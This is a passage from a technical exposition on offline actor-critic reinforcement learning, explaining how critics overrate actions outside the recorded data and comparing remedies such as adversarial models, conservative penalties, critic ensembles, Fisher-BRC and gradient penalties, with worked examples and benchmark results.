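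Krishna (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested a related idea on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's preferences and grades a language model's outputs. Krishna periodically froze the language model and retrained the reward model on the preference data closest to the language model's current behaviour. This gave better results and faster learning than standard RLHF. The experiment supports focusing the reward model on relevant data, but because all the preferences came from a fixed dataset, it doesn't test whether new judgments can keep up with the language model as it changes.

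The reply is more convincing for ordinary DDPG than for COMs, because DDPG keeps collecting rewards near the actor's current output, while COMs gets no measurements of the designs it finds.

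## Training on a fixed dataset: following the critic's gradient out of the data

An actor trained offline is in much the same position as a COMs search. The program learns from a fixed dataset of transitions, such as driving logs or recordings of a robot, and can't try an action to see what happens. The actor can still follow the critic's slope to out-of-distribution actions (those unlike the actions in the data for similar states), but no new reward will correct the critic's estimates there.

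### Why the errors stay

In online training, a false peak tends to shrink, as in the first worked example, because the program tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than the critic predicted, and lowers the critic's value for that action. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, point out that offline training lacks this feedback. The critic's targets include its own value for the action the actor now chooses. If that action isn't in the data, no update compares its value with a reward, but an overestimate still raises the targets for earlier states.

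For example, suppose a one-step task has actions from −1 to 1 and a true value of $a-a^2$, but the data cover only actions from −0.3 to 0.3. The best-fitting straight line is $a-0.03$, with a root-mean-square error of just 0.027 on those data. At action 1, the line gives 0.97, but the true value is 0, so an actor that starts at 0 and follows the line's gradient climbs to action 1 and earns nothing. The best action, 0.5, would have earned 0.25, and the best recorded one 0.21. A critic that fitted the data perfectly and then continued in a straight line at the same slope beyond 0.3 would still give action 1 a value of 0.49.

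Online training would reveal the error early. At action 0.6 the program would earn 0.24 where the line predicts 0.57, and training on that result would lower the critic's estimate there. Smoothing doesn't help offline, because this critic has no narrow peak to flatten. Its slope leads out of the data, and averaging a straight line over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged.

An and colleagues ran ordinary soft actor-critic on fixed datasets for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained online gets 100. On recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, it scored −0.8, while imitating the recorded actions scored 91.8. On the full replay buffer from an expert's training, which includes the mistakes made along the way, the same algorithm scored 86.8, slightly more than any of the offline methods in the comparison. Recorded mistakes evidently provide some of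 the corrections that the critic would get from trial and error online. They aren't always enough, since the algorithm scored only 41 and 28 on the equivalent Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

A program can also learn a model of the environment from the data and practise in that, but then the actor may exploit the model's errors instead. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, respond by training the model against the actor. The model's loss is

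$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\phi}-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log \hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat T_\phi$ is the model's prediction of the next state and reward, $D$ is the dataset, and $V^{\pi}_{\phi}$ is the return the current policy would get inside the model. The second term holds the predictions in place where there are data. Elsewhere only the first term acts, and it makes the outcomes worse. In the small example, the simulated reward at action 1 would fall until the actor turned back.

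Across 12 robot datasets, the average score was 69 with these adversarial updates and 58 without them. On some datasets, however, Rigter and colleagues got their best result without them, so this problem does not arise on every dataset.

### Guiding a flow policy with the critic's slope

A flow policy turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps. A network called the velocity field supplies the direction of each step and learns by imitating recorded actions. Flow policies are popular for offline data because they can represent several separate groups of good actions, which a policy with a single output can't.

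Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy by imitation alone and train a critic separately. The two meet only when the program acts. At each of ten steps the program adds a slope $g$ from the critic to the velocity $v$:

$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\left(v(s,a_t,t)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,g\right),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), $\delta$ is 0.1 and $1/\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Since the critic never changes during this search and the actor has no weights to update, the experiment isolates the question of what happens when a program climbs a fixed critic.

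Choosing where to measure the slope is difficult because the critic learned from finished actions, and $a_t$ is still partly noise. In these tasks, an action is a block of five robot commands with five numbers each. If every number must lie between −1 and 1, all 25 numbers in the starting noise fall within that range only about 7 times in 100,000. An earlier method, QFQL, still uses the critic's slope at $a_t$, which Zhou and colleagues call the out-of-distribution gradient.

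A more principled choice is to run the remaining steps, take the slope at the finished action and carry it back through all of them by the chain rule. This is slow, and the result changes a lot when $a_t$ changes slightly. The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, Q-guided flow (QGF), instead guesses the finished action with one long step,

$$\hat a_1=a_t+(1-t)\,v(s,a_t,t),$$

and uses the critic's slope at $\hat a_1$ directly. A variant, QGF-Jacobian, multiplies that slope by the rate at which $\hat a_1$ changes with $a_t$, as the chain rule requires. All the methods used the same critic. The success rates below are averages over 20 simulated manipulation tasks, with ten runs each.

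| Method | Slope that guides each step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| QGF | At the estimate $\hat a_1$, used unchanged | 53% |
| QGF-Jacobian | At $\hat a_1$, carried back through the long step | 48% |
| QFQL | At the noisy action $a_t$ | 44% |
| Full backpropagation | At the finished action, carried back through every step | 39% |

Zhou and colleagues then compared the methods' actions with those from a best-of-many search, which draws several actions from the imitation policy and keeps the one with the highest critic value. The comparison covered the 20 tasks, 256 observations and four runs. QGF's actions scored about as well on the critic as the search's did. Actions from the out-of-distribution gradient scored higher than both, and were also the farthest from the best-of-many action and from their nearest neighbours in the dataset.

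QFQL reached the highest critic values and strayed furthest from the data, yet it solved fewer tasks than QGF. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it exploits the critic. That is the natural reading, but it is an inference, because they didn't compare the critic's values for those actions with the returns the actions earned. The gap also varied by task. On the tasks with three cubes, QFQL succeeded 50% of the time and QGF 70%, but on the "scene" tasks both reached 87%.

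Part of the trouble may have a cause other than false values. In a one-dimensional demonstration, Zhou and colleagues defined the critic by an exact formula, a hill centred on the best action with no false peaks. Guidance from the slope at the noisy action still ended in the wrong place at every strength they tried. In a preliminary experiment on one group of puzzle tasks, QFQL also still did worse than QGF after the program collected new data online. If overrated actions were the only cause, trying them should have narrowed the gap.

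Zhou and colleagues trained the critic with implicit Q-learning, which never puts the policy's own action into a target. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the critic's values for the recorded actions, weighting errors nine times as heavily when the critic's value is above $V$ as when it is below, so $V$ ends up near the values of the better recorded actions. The target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, so inflated values at unfamiliar actions can't spread backward through it. Any false values reached by following the gradient must have come from the network's generalization, as in the example with the straight line. The large distances from the data suggest broad slopes rather than narrow peaks near recorded actions, though nobody plotted them.

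QGF doesn't entirely avoid unfamiliar actions either. For a perfectly trained flow, the estimate at the first step is the average recorded action for that state, which can lie in the empty space between two separate groups of actions. Stronger guidance raised QGF's success on most tasks up to a point and then lowered it, apparently by pushing actions outside the data. Training the critic on half or a quarter of the dataset hurt performance on some tasks, while reducing the imitation policy's training data by the same amounts made little difference.

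The simplest way to use the critic's gradient, taking a few steps along it from the finished action, did worst, succeeding in only 12% of attempts. Tuning selected the smallest available step size for every group of tasks, which suggests that larger steps did harm. With such small steps, the method may have hardly improved on plain imitation.

### Lowering the critic at the policy's own action

If a program can't correct an overrated action by trying it, it can lower the value anyway, as COMs does for designs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the 2020 method on which COMs based its penalty, adds this term to the critic's loss:

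$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high critic values. Sampling from it takes time. In An and colleagues' tests, CQL took 38 seconds per thousand updates, compared with 21 for ordinary soft actor-critic.

Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, use a cheaper version. Their method, SQAM, changes the weights of a flow policy so that its finished actions score higher. Adjoint matching, the technique it builds on, carries the critic's slope back from the finished action through each step of the flow. SQAM skips that calculation and multiplies the slope by the flow time, so a step halfway through gets half the slope. This makes the policy depend very directly on the critic's slope at one action, and without further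 changes it worked badly on the harder manipulation tasks. Dong and colleagues therefore added a value penalty to the critic's loss,

$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the action the policy has just produced for its own update and $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded one. The penalty treats $a_\pi$ as fixed, so it changes the critic and not the policy. CQL lowers the critic across a whole distribution of actions. The value penalty lowers it at the single action whose slope the policy is about to use, and needs no extra samples.

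If the critic could set each value separately, the penalty would raise a recorded action's value by $c/2$ above its target, or 0.15 at the usual setting of 0.3. At an unrecorded $a_\pi$ there is no target, so, as with COMs, only the network's generalization limits how far the value falls. Where the policy reproduces the recorded action, the two terms cancel. For nearby actions,

$$Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\approx\nabla_a Q(s,a_\pi)^{\top}(a_\pi-a_{\text{data}}),$$

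so the penalty also reduces the slope along the line that leads from the data to the policy's action. It leaves the other directions alone, unlike Fisher-BRC and related methods that penalize the size of the slope itself.

An ablation tested the penalty on a three-cube task and a four-cube task, with four runs each. The penalty raised SQAM's success rate by 48.5 percentage points on the first task and 78 on the second. It raised the success rate of TRQAM, a related method that carries the slope back exactly, by 18 and 23 points. Dong and colleagues had predicted a smaller gain for TRQAM because it uses the critic's slope less directly. TRQAM's usual success rates on these tasks were only 42% and 18%, so a ceiling doesn't explain its smaller gains.

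Two common alternatives barely helped on the same tasks. One was a critic in the style of implicit Q-learning, which has no constraint at $a_\pi$ because it never evaluates that action during training. The other was a penalty in the critic's targets on the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

Across 50 tasks, SQAM averaged 75% success against TRQAM's 68%, with the largest gains on the hardest groups. The penalty made little difference on most other groups, and it lowered success on tasks with two cubes, so Dong and colleagues switched it off there. They didn't measure whether the critic had overrated the policy's actions before the penalty lowered their values. The ablation shows that the critic's values at those actions matter a lot, and false values are the most likely reason.

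The method also worked on a real two-armed robot. After offline training, it flipped a plastic bag in 20 of 30 attempts, compared with 15 for imitation. Further online training raised this to 25. The gain is consistent with new data correcting the critic, but the policy also trained for 10,000 more steps.

Lowering values outside the data can itself create maxima. Rigter and colleagues tested COMBO, which trains in a learned model with a CQL-style penalty, on a task with one action dimension where the data cover several separate ranges of actions. The penalty lowered the critic's values between these ranges. This left a local maximum at each range throughout training, and the actor could get stuck at a poor one.

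RAMBO's critic started out too high everywhere and came down gradually as the model was trained against the actor, which gave the actor time to cross the region between covered actions. RAMBO scored 1.49 on average over 20 runs and COMBO scored 1.41, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. COMBO's critic may be right at the covered actions and too low only between them, so its maxima aren't spurious peaks, but an actor that follows the gradient still stops at them.

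### Taking the minimum of many critics

Disagreement between critics can also be a sign that a value is a guess. Critics that start from different random weights should agree on recorded actions, where the data constrain them, and disagree elsewhere. An and colleagues' SAC-N is soft actor-critic with $N$ critics instead of two, and it uses the lowest of their values for both the targets and the actor's updates.

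If the critics' values for an action are independent and normally distributed around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of them is on average

$$m-k_N\,\sigma,$$

where $k_N$ grows from the 0.56 of TD3's two critics to 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.04 for five hundred. The minimum is thus a penalty on disagreement, and one that grows slowly. An and colleagues checked this with ten critics on HalfCheetah. The gap between the average and the minimum was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, and so was the standard deviation. An actor doesn't choose random actions, though. It looks for actions where even the lowest critic is high, and the disagreement there could be much smaller.

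Taking the minimum over several critics removes a false peak only if at least one of them lacks it. If each critic independently had a 90% chance of containing the peak, ten critics would all share it 35% of the time, and fifty would all share it 0.5% of the time. But networks that learn from the same data don't err independently. In the straight-line example, any number of critics could fit the same line and all give action 1 a value of 0.97.

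An and colleagues made this precise near the data. Let the critics agree exactly at a recorded action $a$, and move a short distance $k$ from it in a direction $w$. The variance of their values there is approximately

$$k^2\,w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w,$$

so all of the disagreement comes from differences between their action gradients. If every critic has the same slope in some direction, the minimum imposes no penalty on a policy that leaves the data that way.

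Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), therefore penalizes agreement between the slopes. It adds to the critics' loss, at recorded actions,

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The values at the recorded actions can stay where they are while the surfaces tilt differently around them. If the tilts cover all directions, at least one critic falls in each direction, and the minimum falls with it.

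The table gives scores for some of the datasets, with the number of critics in brackets. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

| Dataset | Imitation | Ordinary SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Hopper, expert | 107.7 | 0.7 | 106.5 | 110.3 (500) | 110.1 (50) |
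| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.7 | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
| Average of 18 datasets | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

EDAC's average is only slightly higher than SAC-N's, but EDAC needed far fewer critics on Hopper. Training SAC-N with 500 critics used 5.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, while training EDAC used 1.8. Both methods chose actions farther from the recorded ones than CQL did, so they weren't succeeding merely by copying the data.

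The clearest evidence that shared slopes matter comes from changing only the penalty. With 50 critics on the medium Hopper data, the score was 7.3 without the penalty and 102.2 with $\eta$ at 0.5. Without it, the actor could evidently still move in some direction along which no critic's value fell. Forcing the critics' values apart at recorded actions didn't work. On expert Walker2d data, this gave raw returns between 20 and 511, against EDAC's 5,236, because the disagreement also grew at the recorded actions and so barely distinguished them from unfamiliar ones.

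The penalty applies to true slopes as well as false ones. If more torque is better at a recorded action, accurate critics should all slope upward there, but EDAC pushes their slopes apart. This may be why strong penalties hurt. With $\eta$ at 5, the score fell to 75.5 on Hopper's medium data and from about 101 to 20.6 on its medium-replay data. On data from a random policy, any penalty lowered the score. Those data cover the actions widely, so more of the critics' agreement is probably correct.

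Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object that SAC-N often needs many critics and can confuse missing data with randomness in the environment. Collecting more data may not help if the policy that generates it systematically avoids some actions, as when a cautious operator always replaces a machine before it can fail. Chenreddy and Delage replace SAC-N's separate minimum for each action with a set of plausible values for all the actions in a state together, and they prove that SAC-N is a special case of this approach. Their method handles only discrete actions, so it doesn't yet apply to an actor that follows the critic's gradient.

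### Overrated actions without a peak

Expert data can produce a critic that is wrong almost everywhere and has no peak. Suppose the true value is again $1-a^2$, whose best action is 0, and the expert's recordings cover only actions within 0.05 of 0, which are all worth between 0.9975 and 1. A critic that gives every action the value 0.9992 fits these data with a root-mean-square error of 0.0007, but overrates action 1 by 0.9992.

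A perfectly flat critic would leave the actor where it was. A trained network will have some slight tilt, which the data can hardly rule out because a slope of 0.01 raises the root-mean-square error by less than 0.0001. An actor that follows this slope to the limit raises the critic's value by 0.01 while its real return falls from 1 to 0. A test for sharp peaks would not flag this critic, because its slope and curvature are close to zero throughout, and averaging would not help because there is no bump to smooth out. Matheron and colleagues' actors drifted in a similar way before they had found any reward.

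An and colleagues' results on expert data fit this account. Ordinary soft actor-critic scored below 1 on all three robots' expert datasets, where imitation scored between 92 and 109. With 50 critics on the expert Hopper data, the score was 2.3 without the penalty on shared slopes and 110.3 with $\eta$ at 0.5. When the data contain almost no information about the slope, the penalty can give the critics different slopes without making them fit the data much worse, and the minimum across critics then decreases in every direction away from the expert's actions. However, sharp false peaks shared by all the critics would have produced the same scores, and the paper has no plots of the critics that could distinguish the two explanations.

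## Penalizing the critic's gradient with respect to the action

EDAC trains many critics to slope in different directions around each recorded action, whereas a gradient penalty needs only the usual one or two. The penalty adds a term to the critic's loss that grows with the size of the action gradient, so training favours a critic whose values vary less with the action. A flat critic has no slope that leads back to the data, so the two offline methods below also pull the actor toward the recorded actions, and the penalty is meant to keep false slopes weaker than that pull.

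### How far a critic can be wrong between recorded actions

Suppose that in one state the critic is within $e$ of the true value at every recorded action. Take some other action $a$, at a distance $d$ from the nearest recorded action $a_0$. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the Lipschitz constants of the critic and the true value, the largest rates at which they change with the action. Between $a_0$ and $a$ the critic changes by at most $K_1d$ and the true value by at most $K_2d$, so

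$$|Q(s,a)-Q^{\mu}(s,a)|\le e+(K_1+K_2)\,d.$$

In the worked example with the false bump, the critic's steepest slope is about 11 and the true value's is 2. If the recorded actions are 0.1 apart, no action is more than 0.05 from one of them. A critic that fits them exactly ($e=0$) can then be wrong by at most $(11+2)\times 0.05=0.65$. The bump is 0.8 high, so it would cause a visible error at one of the recorded actions. If training limits the critic's slope to 2, the maximum error falls to 0.2.

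The cap also limits the harm from a wide search. The greedy action's critic value is at least as high as that of the best recorded action. If the fit is exact, the greedy action's true value can therefore be lower than the best recorded action's by no more than the cap.

An actor that climbs in small steps gets less protection. Suppose the critic is exact at 0.55 and 0.65 and its slope never exceeds 2. The critic's value can still rise from 0.698 at 0.55 to 0.738 at 0.57, then fall to 0.578 at 0.65. An actor coming from the right stops at 0.57 and earns 0.675, only slightly more than the 0.64 it earned on the original false peak. A penalty that keeps pushing the slope toward zero works better here, because the flattest curve through both points is a straight line, which has no peak between them.

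The bound weakens quickly as actions get farther from the data. In the offline example with the straight-line critic, action 1 was 0.7 from the nearest recorded action. The critic's error there was 0.06, and neither slope exceeded 1 between the two actions, so the bound allows an error of up to 1.46 at action 1. The actual error at action 1 was 0.97, even though the critic was never steep.

The distance to the nearest recorded action grows with extra action dimensions. In six dimensions, with 64 recorded actions placed at ±0.5 in every dimension, each corner of the action space is 1.22 from the nearest recorded action. With both slopes still at most 2, the cap at the corners is 4.9.

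The buffer also rarely holds two actions for the same state, so in practice the nearest recorded pair differs in its state as well. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, cover this case for an idealized model of very wide networks. If $x$ is a state-action pair and $x_0$ the nearest recorded one, at distance $d$, they prove that

$$|Q(x)-Q(x_0)|\le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_0\|)}\,\sqrt d+2d\right)$$

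for some constant $C$. This limits how far the critic's value can move, not how wrong it is, since the true value can move too. In a small task on a line, their critics had low errors inside the region spanned by the data and near its edges, and struggled beyond it. Their method, DOGE, reduces the other factor in the bound. It leaves the critic's slope alone and trains the actor to stay within a learned measure of distance from the data.

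### Fisher-BRC: a critic built on the data's own density

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, build the pull toward the data into the critic. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first estimates $b(a\mid s)$, the probability density of the recorded actions in each state, by fitting a mixture of five bell curves. It then writes the critic as

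$$Q(s,a)=O(s,a)+\log b(a\mid s),$$

where the offset $O$ is a neural network. The log-density falls steeply away from the data. If the recorded actions follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, its slope at a distance of 0.5 from the centre is 50, pointing back toward the centre.

If the offset depended only on the state, the actor could do no better than copy the data. An unrestricted offset has the opposite problem, because the network can cancel the log-density and become an ordinary critic again. Fisher-BRC therefore penalizes the offset's action gradient. Its critic loss is

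$$J(O+\log b)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\|\nabla_aO(s,a)\|^2\big],$$

where $J$ is the usual squared error against the bootstrapped target, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1.

Penalizing the offset's slope has an advantage over penalizing the whole critic's slope at the policy's actions. Any smooth critic has zero slope at the top of a peak, so a penalty on its slope vanishes if the policy's actions sit exactly there. In Fisher-BRC, the offset's slope at a peak must cancel the slope of the log-density, so the penalty doesn't vanish unless the log-density is also flat there. In the bell-curve example, a peak at a distance of 0.5 requires an offset slope of 50, which adds $0.1\times50^2=250$ to the loss at that action.

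The penalty also has a statistical meaning. Define the critic's Boltzmann policy as the distribution that favours actions exponentially in their value, $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)}/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Fisher divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ compares the slopes of their log-densities:

$$F(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\|\nabla_a\log p(a)-\nabla_a\log q(a)\|^2\big].$$

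Since $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, $\nabla_a\log\pi_Q=\nabla_aQ$. Putting in the formula for the critic gives

$$F(\pi_Q,b)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_Q}\big[\|\nabla_aQ-\nabla_a\log b\|^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_Q}\big[\|\nabla_aO\|^2\big].$$

The penalty thus keeps the Boltzmann policy close to the policy that produced the data. Sampling from $\pi_Q$ takes a lot of computation, so Fisher-BRC samples from its actor, which it trains in the style of soft actor-critic. Such an actor approximates $\pi_Q$ only if its entropy bonus has a weight of 1. In early experiments, Kostrikov and colleagues saw little difference when they evaluated the penalty at recorded actions instead, so the choice of sampling distribution may not matter much.

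Because the divergence compares slopes, it barely depends on the relative size of well-separated groups of actions. The offset can be flat within each group but higher in one, with its slope confined to the empty space between them, where the policy rarely samples. This is useful because the actor can then favor the better group with little penalty.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the method on a one-step task with actions from −1 to 1. They recorded 1,000 actions between −0.25 and 0.25, where the reward is $|a|-0.125$, so the best recorded actions lie at the two edges of that range. An ordinary critic's values tend to keep rising past the edges. They tried to counter this by adding a penalty on distance from the data to the actor's objective, as the earlier method BRAC does. Depending on the penalty's weight, the best action under this objective was either far outside the data or close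 to 0.

Fisher-BRC's critic peaked near both edges of the data for every penalty weight plotted. This can happen because the log of the best-fitting density of the type used falls by 8 per unit on either side of 0, so the offset must rise by 9 per unit within the data to reproduce the reward's slope of 1. Beyond the edges, there are no rewards to fit, so the penalty flattens the offset and the falling log-density turns the critic downward.

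### Benchmarks and the sweep over penalty weights

The table gives scores for some of the 15 simulated robot datasets, and the mean covers all 15. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. These scores can't be compared with those in An and colleagues' table.

| Dataset | Imitation | BRAC | CQL | Fisher-BRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 107.0 | 3.8 | 103.5 | 108.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 31.2 | 30.5 | 99.4 |
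| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 72.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 11.3 | −0.3 | 16.5 | 41.8 |
| Walker2d, expert | 125.7 | −0.2 | 107.2 | 103.0 |
| Mean of 15 | 45.3 | 18.9 | 57.7 | 68.1 |

Medium Hopper alone accounts for 44% of Fisher-BRC's lead over CQL. BRAC's near-zero scores on expert data are stronger evidence for restricting the critic. BRAC pulls its actor toward the data but leaves the critic unrestricted, and the critic's false slopes can evidently overcome that pull. Fisher-BRC was also faster than CQL, taking 7.6 hours for a million steps, including the density estimate, compared with 16.3 hours.

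Kostrikov and colleagues then varied the penalty weight. With $\lambda=0$, performance collapsed on most tasks, and in some cases at least one run produced invalid numbers. The log-density alone is therefore not enough. The invalid numbers suggest that the critic's values grew without limit through bootstrapping, which can happen with or without narrow peaks.

With $\lambda=1$, results were more stable on expert data but worse on medium data. Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this to the strong penalty, which they say makes the offset nearly constant across actions. They didn't measure the offset, but their explanation is consistent with the math, since with a constant offset the critic's Boltzmann policy is exactly the policy that produced the data. Copying that policy works well only if the data come from an expert.

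### A direct limit on the critic's slope

The second method does not change the critic's form. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied datasets that mix expert recordings with poor ones. It started from TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 whose actor maximizes the critic's value minus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. TD3+BC scored 104.5 on expert Walker2d data, but only 14.2 when random actions replaced 30% of the recordings.

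Gao and colleagues traced the failure to states that only the random policy visited. As the actor improved, it moved away from the random actions recorded there and toward actions with no data. This always happened after the policy had reached a good score. At the same time, the critic's action gradients became extremely large, so they added a penalty on slopes above 1:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\|\nabla_aQ(s,a)\|-1\big)^2\Big].$$

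For each state in the batch, the published code draws 16 actions uniformly at random from the whole action range. It applies the penalty to both critics every fifth training step. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 on most tasks. The penalty and a second change, described below, together lengthened training from 160 to 173 minutes.

Gao and colleagues also tried evaluating the penalty at recorded actions and at the actor's own output, instead of at random actions, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the critic was too steep over large regions. If isolated bumps like the worked example's had caused the failures, a penalty at the actor's output should have worked much better than one at random actions, which would almost never land on such a bump in six action dimensions. With width 0.05 in each dimension, the bump would add only about 0.000006 to the mean squared slope over the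 action space, compared with 5.7 in one dimension.

Large slopes can also result from large values. If bootstrapping multiplies a critic's values by 1,000, its slopes grow by the same factor and its shape stays the same. Gao and colleagues didn't compare the critic's slopes with the true ones, so their experiments show that the critic had become far too steep, but not that it had spurious peaks.

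### The bound on the true slope

To justify the penalty, Gao and colleagues argue that the true action value can't be arbitrarily steep. They assume that the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit change in the action, and that the next action changes by at most $L<1$ per unit change in the present one. The proof follows the effect of a small change in the present action through time. The current reward changes at a rate of at most $L_r$. The next action changes at a rate of at most $L$, which changes the next reward at a rate of at most $L L_r$, discounted by $\gamma$, and so on. Summing over all steps, and bounding each of the $N$ action components separately, gives

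$$\|\nabla_aQ^{\mu}(s,a)\|\le\sqrt N\,L_r\,(1+\gamma L+\gamma^2L^2+\cdots)=\frac{\sqrt N\,L_r}{1-\gamma L}.$$

The proof overlooks that an action also changes the next state, which can change later rewards even if every later action stays the same. Suppose the reward equals the current state, the next state equals the current action, and the actor outputs the same action everywhere. The reward doesn't depend directly on the action and the next action never changes, so $L_r$ and $L$ are both zero, which makes the bound on the true slope zero. But raising the action by 1 raises the next reward by 1, so the true slope is $\gamma$ and the theorem is false as stated.

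Adding the missing effect repairs it. For a deterministic environment, let $R_s$ and $R_a$ bound how fast the reward changes with the state and the action, let $F_s$ and $F_a$ do the same for the next state, and let $P$ bound how fast the actor's output changes with the state. If $\gamma(F_s+F_aP)<1$, then

$$\|\nabla_aQ^{\mu}(s,a)\|\le R_a+\gamma F_a\,\frac{R_s+R_aP}{1-\gamma(F_s+F_aP)}.$$

In the counterexample this gives exactly $\gamma$. The condition is strict because the effect of a small disturbance must grow by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step. A robot close to falling over can violate it. The restricted locomotion tasks also violate the smoothness assumptions, because their true values are discontinuous.

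The threshold of 1 is a tuning choice, since a bound of this kind doesn't justify it even where the bound holds. With six action dimensions, $L_r=1$, $L=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the original formula allows a slope of 4.9.

### Results on mixed data

The table shows scores on Walker2d as random data replace more of the expert data. The last column shows scores with both the gradient penalty and the second change, which weakens the pull toward recorded actions that the critic rates poorly.

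| Random share | TD3+BC | IQL | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104.5 | 105.6 | 75.6 | 102.9 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 105.2 | 100.0 | 104.1 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 102.9 | 95.0 | 104.3 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 92.2 | 82.5 | 104.4 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 100.2 |

On HalfCheetah with 70% random data, the two changes raised TD3+BC from 67.6 to 99.8. On Hopper, ordinary TD3+BC already scored about 112 at every level, so the problem on Walker2d doesn't occur in every task. The largest recoveries were on a simulated hand with 24 joints. When 30% of the data for its door-opening task was poor, the score rose from 0 to 105. The poor data for this task came from an imitation policy instead of random actions.

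Gao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Walker2d. With 30% or 50% random data, the gradient penalty prevented a complete collapse, and the second change brought performance back to expert level. With 10% random data, performance didn't collapse even without the penalty, and the second change was effective by itself. The near-perfect scores in the last column therefore aren't due to the penalty alone. The two changes also interact, because the second relies on the critic to identify bad actions. On one Walker2d dataset, the penalized critic ranked expert actions above random ones even while its policy was still performing poorly, whereas the ordinary critic failed to do so even while its policy was performing well.

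Implicit Q-learning (IQL) mostly avoided the collapse without any gradient penalty. Its total on the hand tasks was 1,963, compared with 1,861 for TD3+BC with both changes. Since IQL never uses the policy's own action in a target, this result supports the view that bootstrapping from unfamiliar actions caused much of the collapse.

The best penalty weight varied with the data. On a mixture of expert and medium recordings, weights of 0.01 to 0.05 stabilized training, and much larger ones interfered with the critic. With 30% or more random data, Gao and colleagues recommend weights between 1 and 5. They also tried penalizing the gradient with respect to the state, which worked much worse.

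Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *HG2P*, got some benefit from a penalty of that second kind in a hierarchical system, where an upper policy sets subgoals and a lower one tries to reach them. An earlier version limited the lower critic's gradient with respect to the action, using a bound computed from a learned model of the environment. HG2P drops the model and limits the gradients with respect to the state and the subgoal instead. This clearly sped up learning on a task where a four-legged robot pushes a block aside, but made little difference in a maze. In a maze with random disturbances, HG2P did worse than the earlier version. Because HG2P does not limit the action gradient, its results provide little evidence about spurious peaks.

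### Penalizing higher derivatives

All of these penalties limit the size of the critic's slope, while the actor needs the slope to be correct, which accurate values don't guarantee. Suppose the critic's error is a ripple, $A\sin(ka)$. Its height is $A$, its steepest slope is $Ak$, and its largest $m$-th derivative is $M=Ak^m$, so

$$Ak=A^{1-1/m}\,M^{1/m}.$$

If training limits only the first derivative ($m=1$), the right-hand side is $M$, and the slope error can stay the same however small the value error becomes. If training limits a higher derivative, the slope error must become small as the value error does. For example, with the third derivative limited to 1, a ripple of height 0.001 can have a slope of at most 0.01.

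Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling*, published in November 2026, build a theory on this idea. Their critic loss includes

$$\lambda_n\sum_j\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\left|\frac{\partial^mQ(s,a)}{\partial a_j^m}\right|^2\right],$$

where $j$ runs over the action components, the states and actions are spread evenly over their whole ranges, and $\lambda_n$ shrinks as the number of transitions $n$ grows. The order $m$ is at least 3.

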